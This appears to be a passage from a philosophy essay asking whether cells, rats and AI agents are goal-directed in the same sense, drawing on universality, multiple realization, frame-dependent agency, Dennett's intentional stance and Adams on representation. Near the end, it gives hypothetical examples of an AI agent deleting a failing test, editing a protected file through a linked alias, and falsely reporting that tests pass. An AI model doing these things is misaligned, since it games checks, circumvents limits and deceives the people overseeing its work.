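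Physicists call this agreement *universality*, and they can explain it. One method, due to Leo Kadanoff, starts with a grid of atoms whose magnetism points up or down. The physicist divides the grid into groups of nine neighbouring atoms and replaces each group with a single "atom" that points the way most of the nine did. The physicist then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, adjusts the forces between neighbours to match, and repeats the process. Each round removes more of what distinguishes nickel from iron, until both reach the same end point. The calculation also shows that the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system remain, which is why the film behaves differently from the block.

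In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Batterman and Rice argue that a very simple model can explain a complicated fluid because their differences can be shown to be irrelevant, not because they share features. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger think instead that the shared dimensions and symmetry explain the fluid's behavior, as shared features do elsewhere in science. Batterman replies that someone still has to show why those two features matter and the rest don't. That seems right, and it applies equally to navigation. Cells, rats and AI agents share some features, but listing them doesn't show that the differences are irrelevant. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often use universality to explain patterns across systems with very different causes and mechanisms, so the idea needn't be limited to critical points.

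A similar result holds for aimless wandering. If very long steps are rare enough, an organism's likely position after many steps follows a bell curve whose width depends on a single number, however the organism moves. Biologists can therefore describe wandering bacteria and amoebas with the same diffusion equation. Lévy walks are an exception because their occasional huge steps never average out.

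Unfortunately for the kind reading, the averaging removes too much. Let p be the probability of finding the wanderer at x, D the rate at which it spreads out, and v its average drift. Then

∂p/∂t = −v ∂p/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x².

Over long distances, this equation describes both a bacterium climbing a steady, shallow gradient of sugar and a pollen grain sinking through still water. The drift velocity v comes from feedback in the bacterium and from gravity in the pollen grain, but the equation no longer shows that difference. For an argument from universality to work, the model would have to remove the difference between proteins and silicon but keep the difference between navigators and falling objects.

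The theorem about integral feedback comes closer. It shows that exact and robust adaptation has the same requirements whether a system is made of proteins or electronics. But adaptation is only one ability of one part of a navigator. For navigation as a whole, the nearest thing to Guggenheim's plot is Endres's comparison of *Dictyostelium* and *E. coli*, in which only the *Dictyostelium* results fell on one curve. Nobody seems to have shown that detailed models of a cell, a rat and an AI agent all reduce to one model that doesn't also describe a mercury droplet.

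### Octopuses, money and corkscrews

Philosophers have a different argument for ignoring material, based on examples instead of a calculation. In the 1960s, some held that every mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam objected in *The Nature of Mental States* that hunger would then have to be the same physical state in a mammal and an octopus. Both animals can be hungry, but Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that their physical states differ, and suggested that a mental state is a *functional* state. A functional state is defined by its place in a table that gives the probabilities of an organism's next state and next action for every combination of present state and sensory input. Such a table is close to a policy with memory. Putnam added that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar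 physical details.

Fodor (1974) made the same point about the sciences in general in *Special Sciences*. According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they trust least and keep the rest. The law applies whether people pay with dollar bills, cheques or strings of shell beads. A physicist could describe each payment, but the descriptions would have nothing interesting in common, so no law of physics would group them. The economist's law can still be true and useful. If goal-directedness is like payment, there could be laws that cover both cells and programs, even though we would never find them through chemistry and computer engineering.

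Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), think philosophers have accepted this too easily. By their standard, two things realise a kind in different ways only if they differ in the features that make them members of it, and differ by more than its members ordinarily do. For example, a red corkscrew and a blue one don't show that there are two ways to be a corkscrew, because colour plays no part in removing corks. Two waiters' corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths don't show it either, because although the length matters, small variations are normal within one design. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two levers do count as two ways to be a corkscrew.

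Many famous examples fail this standard, as Janet Levin (2016) explains in a review of the book. One supposed example of vision in a different mechanism comes from ferrets that experimenters rewired so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ferrets, and they saw better the more closely the cells had rearranged themselves to resemble ordinary visual cortex. Octopuses differ from us in psychology as well as in brain structure. Where physical differences are too large to dismiss, as with memory in sea slugs and people, Polger and Shapiro split the kind, treating "memory" as a loose heading for several abilities.

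Polger and Shapiro's standard can be applied to two cells that climb gradients. *E. coli* compares readings over time, while *Dictyostelium* apparently compares them across its body. Each cell relies on its comparison to climb, and the difference between the two methods is far larger than any between two healthy bacteria. This looks like a real case of two mechanisms for one ability. But misreadings affect the two cells differently, so Polger and Shapiro could split gradient climbing into two kinds, just as they split memory. They don't say exactly how large a difference in performance must be to justify a split. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts most of their standard and concludes that real cases in biology are more common than they suggest.

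By contrast, a bacterium's methyl groups and a car's cruise control both keep a running total of past errors. By the corkscrew standard, they are one design in two materials, like an aluminium and a steel waiter's corkscrew. Substrate independence therefore doesn't need multiple realisation, because the same mechanism can work in different materials. Polger and Shapiro's scepticism doesn't undermine substrate independence in such cases, but it does count against inferring a shared kind from similar behaviour when the mechanisms differ.

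Polger and Shapiro say that we can't just assume that a machine with a mind like ours would differ from a brain in any relevant way. Janet Levin has a related worry that if electronic circuits can be "relevantly" like brains, the standard for being alike is very loose, and the case starts to look like multiple realisation after all. Whichever label is right, the claim needs evidence. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro insist that even the weaker claim that minds could exist in other materials needs evidence.

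If goal-directedness has many different mechanisms, Millikan's argument in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* implies that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences. Defenders of the kind reading would not welcome this conclusion. The reason is presumably that a law found by studying one mechanism gives us no grounds to expect the same law in another. Fodor's example of money suggests that some laws do hold across different mechanisms, and models of habituation that fit both animals and *Stentor* give his side a little support. Showing that there is a single science of goals would take many more such successes, including some with AI agents.

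Baysan, in a review of Polger and Shapiro's book, asks whether fish swim. They don't if swimming means doing exactly what people do in the water. Most of us would rather define swimming as moving through water under one's own power, which fish do. The broader definition is better for most purposes, but an engineer would learn less from it about how to build a fin.

### Can a rock have a goal?

One argument against treating a model's fit as an achievement is that anything fits if the observer is free to choose the labels. Putnam had already conceded, in a parenthesis, that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, and in 1988, after turning against functionalism, he used this as an objection to it. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in precisely the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments can be labelled r₁,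 r₂, r₃ and r₄. If A is defined as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly argued that a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, because somewhere in it a pattern of moving molecules matches the program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to run a program, a physical system must match what the program did and also what it would have done if it had started in another state or received another input. The labels on the rock cover only the four states it passed through, so they don't show what it would have done otherwise. Chalmers noticed that a rock with a reliable clock and a dial could still meet this condition for simple programs that take no input. So he also required each part of the program's state to match a separate part of the physical system, with the right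 result for every combination. A program with 20 on-off parts has more than a million combinations, and an ordinary rock will not produce the right results for them.

For navigators, the fair test of the descriptive reading serves the same purpose, because it uses new starting points and obstacles. It excludes the rock but not the spring, which responds regularly to every push. Chalmers's answer can establish that a system really follows a certain policy. Whether the policy serves a goal is a separate question, and two papers from 2025 argue that its answer also depends on the observer's choices.

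Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from the enactive definition of an agent, which they divide into four conditions. Each, they argue, depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- An agent needs a boundary. A person feeling the way with a stick can be one system with the stick or without it.
- It must be the source of its own actions. Whether it is depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
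- It must have a goal. But if the reward is zero whatever happens, every possible behaviour earns the maximum, so this "goal" fits a rat, a rock and everything else.
- It must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if the rule itself has to change.

They call these four choices together a *reference frame*. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof for later.

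A description can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the seats and 105 relative to the ground, and anyone can convert one number into the other. Frames for agency don't yet have a conversion rule, which is a real gap. Even so, wanting milk is a more informative goal to attribute than the goal with zero reward, which rules nothing out and so predicts nothing. The zero-reward goal would score zero on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed.

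The choice of boundary is a bigger problem for the view that a shared model shows a shared kind. Nearly everyone draws a rat's boundary at its skin, but an AI agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. The agent gets feedback from its surroundings, as a rat does, if the boundary includes its tools, but not if the boundary encloses only a single forward pass of the language model. The claim that the agent has goals in the same sense as a rat could therefore be true under one boundary and false under the other.

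Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three descriptions fit what it does.

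Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece, or which part it would take if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. Experiments like the devaluation tests on rats could answer both questions, and their results don't depend on the observer. After enough tests, the remaining question is mostly one of wording, such as whether to say that a mouse that accepts any dairy product "wants cheese". Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that the possible tests are endless, especially when several agents react to one another. That is true, but the possible tests of whether salt dissolves in water are endless too, and chemists can still establish that it does.

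Their other argument rests on an experiment on goals inside artificial networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, though they allow that the program's limitations may explain the result. A simpler check would be to give each network examples from both tasks and see how it sorts them. If that revealed the task, there would be a fact about what each network does that is hard to find in its raw weights. The researchers who found maps inside language models looked at the models' internal activity as they ran.

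Rajcic and Søgaard don't want to abandon such measures, and they accept that goals can be a useful working assumption. They mainly want researchers to state their assumptions. That is good advice for anyone comparing a cell with a program, whether or not they think goals depend on the observer.

### Better and worse attributions

On Daniel Dennett's view, most of this is right, but not all attributions are equal. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* is to apply the laws of physics. The *design stance* is to assume that the thing will work as it is meant to, as people do with an alarm clock. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and to expect it to do whatever makes sense given them.

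In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the phone asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would reach the same prediction after an enormous amount of work, and would be amazed that the eavesdropper managed it. Dennett concludes that people's behaviour has a real pattern, which the Martian would miss by using only physics. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, by contrast, adds nothing to what we already know about lecterns.

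Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle for choosing a frame, which is to pick the one that predicts or explains most. It sorts the navigators fairly well. Physics is enough for the mercury droplet. For *E. coli*, a few equations about receptors and methyl groups predict when the cell will tumble. They also predict that it will swim towards a chemical it can't eat, while assuming that it wants food would suggest that it won't. Nobody can calculate a rat's next move on a changing floor from its neurons, but assuming that the rat wants the milk and remembers some of the layout helps a great deal in predicting it.

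The intentional stance is useful for an AI agent too, since nobody can work through its billions of weights by hand. Observers can also use it to compare how well different goals describe the agent. If an agent deletes a failing test, "it is trying to make the tests pass" predicts this, but "it is trying to repair the program" does not. Two observers could agree on that even if they disagreed about what goals are.

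Chis-Ciure and Levin say that attributions of cognition are relative to an observer, and they cite Dennett in support. In a 2020 essay, Dennett and Levin also defended talk of goals in cells. But if having a goal means that the intentional stance is useful, then a cell and an AI agent have goals "in the same sense" only as far as the stance is useful for both, and it is not very useful for a bacterium. It might also become less useful for flatworms as biologists learn more about how their tissue works. Dennett could say that the pattern is there whether or not anyone needs it. Engineers who know every part of a cruise control, for example, still find it convenient to talk about the chosen speed. Even so, the strength of the pattern will differ from one system to the next.

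### Being about something, and being wrong about it

Some philosophers require more than successful prediction before they count a system as cognitive. Fred Adams argued in 2018 that researchers who credit bacteria and plants with cognition are no longer talking about cognition. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary of his view, a cognitive state must represent something, represent it under a particular aspect, and be capable of being wrong.

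The demand about aspects is the least familiar. Sims quotes Adams's example of a person in a room that is getting warmer. Warmer air has molecules with more energy of motion on average, so someone who senses the warmth also senses that energy. But a person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. To have a thought is to think of a thing in one way and not another, while a thermometer only responds to the temperature. Adams thinks a bacterium is like the thermometer, because it processes information and behaves adaptively but has no states that are true or false.

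Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that regenerating tissue has all three features in a basic form. They count the flatworm's voltage pattern as a representation of a body that doesn't exist yet. The pattern works only because the cells interpret it, somewhat as readers interpret a word, and doesn't physically force the tissue into shape. Tissues also make mistakes in reading the pattern and responding to it, and these mistakes lead to abnormal bodies.

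Even if the tissue stores a target, this reply seems to confuse representations that specify what to do with representations that describe how things are. A shopping list specifies what to buy, so a shopper can fail to follow it, but the list can't be false. A pattern that specifies what cells should build is similar, so it doesn't meet Adams's requirement for states that can be false. The reply is even weaker on the requirement about aspects. A cell would have to treat the same thing differently depending on how the cell represented that thing, and it is hard to think of a flatworm experiment that would show this.

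Sims questions the standard, which is the better approach. Cognitive scientists study plenty of behaviour that doesn't involve concepts. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that it stays in a steady position in view, without working out where it will land. Adams can't say that cognition is what cognitive scientists study and then leave out the parts that don't fit the definition. Sims agrees that cognition has to be about something, but puts this on a continuum, measured by how far into the future an organism's internal states can guide its behaviour, with bacteria near one end and people near the other. This is a reasonable description of how cognition might have evolved, but it leaves open whether bacteria and people have enough in common for us to draw conclusions about one from the other.

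AI agents may come closer to meeting Adams's demands than cells do. Suppose an agent is told never to change a file called "settings", and the file "options" is a link to the same file. If the agent edits "options" but refuses to touch "settings", it is treating one thing differently under two names. It may also report that all the tests pass when they don't. Adams could object that the agent's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training data, and that nothing inside the agent means anything to it. Still, the agent seems to do better than a bacterium on Adams's demands and worse on the requirement of self-maintenance, so people who reject the kind reading evidently disagree about which of the three systems to leave out.

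None of this settles whether any of these systems is conscious. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness, though they think we should take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains. A system could have goals without feeling anything, whether it has them in a limited sense, like a thermostat, or in a much fuller sense, as an AI agent might. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive and on the way living bodies regulate themselves. If so, a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated storm is not wet. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also connects mind with life, and emphasises the physical activity of nervous systems, such as large-scale electrical rhythms, which ordinary computers lack even when they run similar calculations. Both could accept that an AI agent pursues goals as a rat does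 and still doubt that it has any experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how a system is organised could have less doubt.
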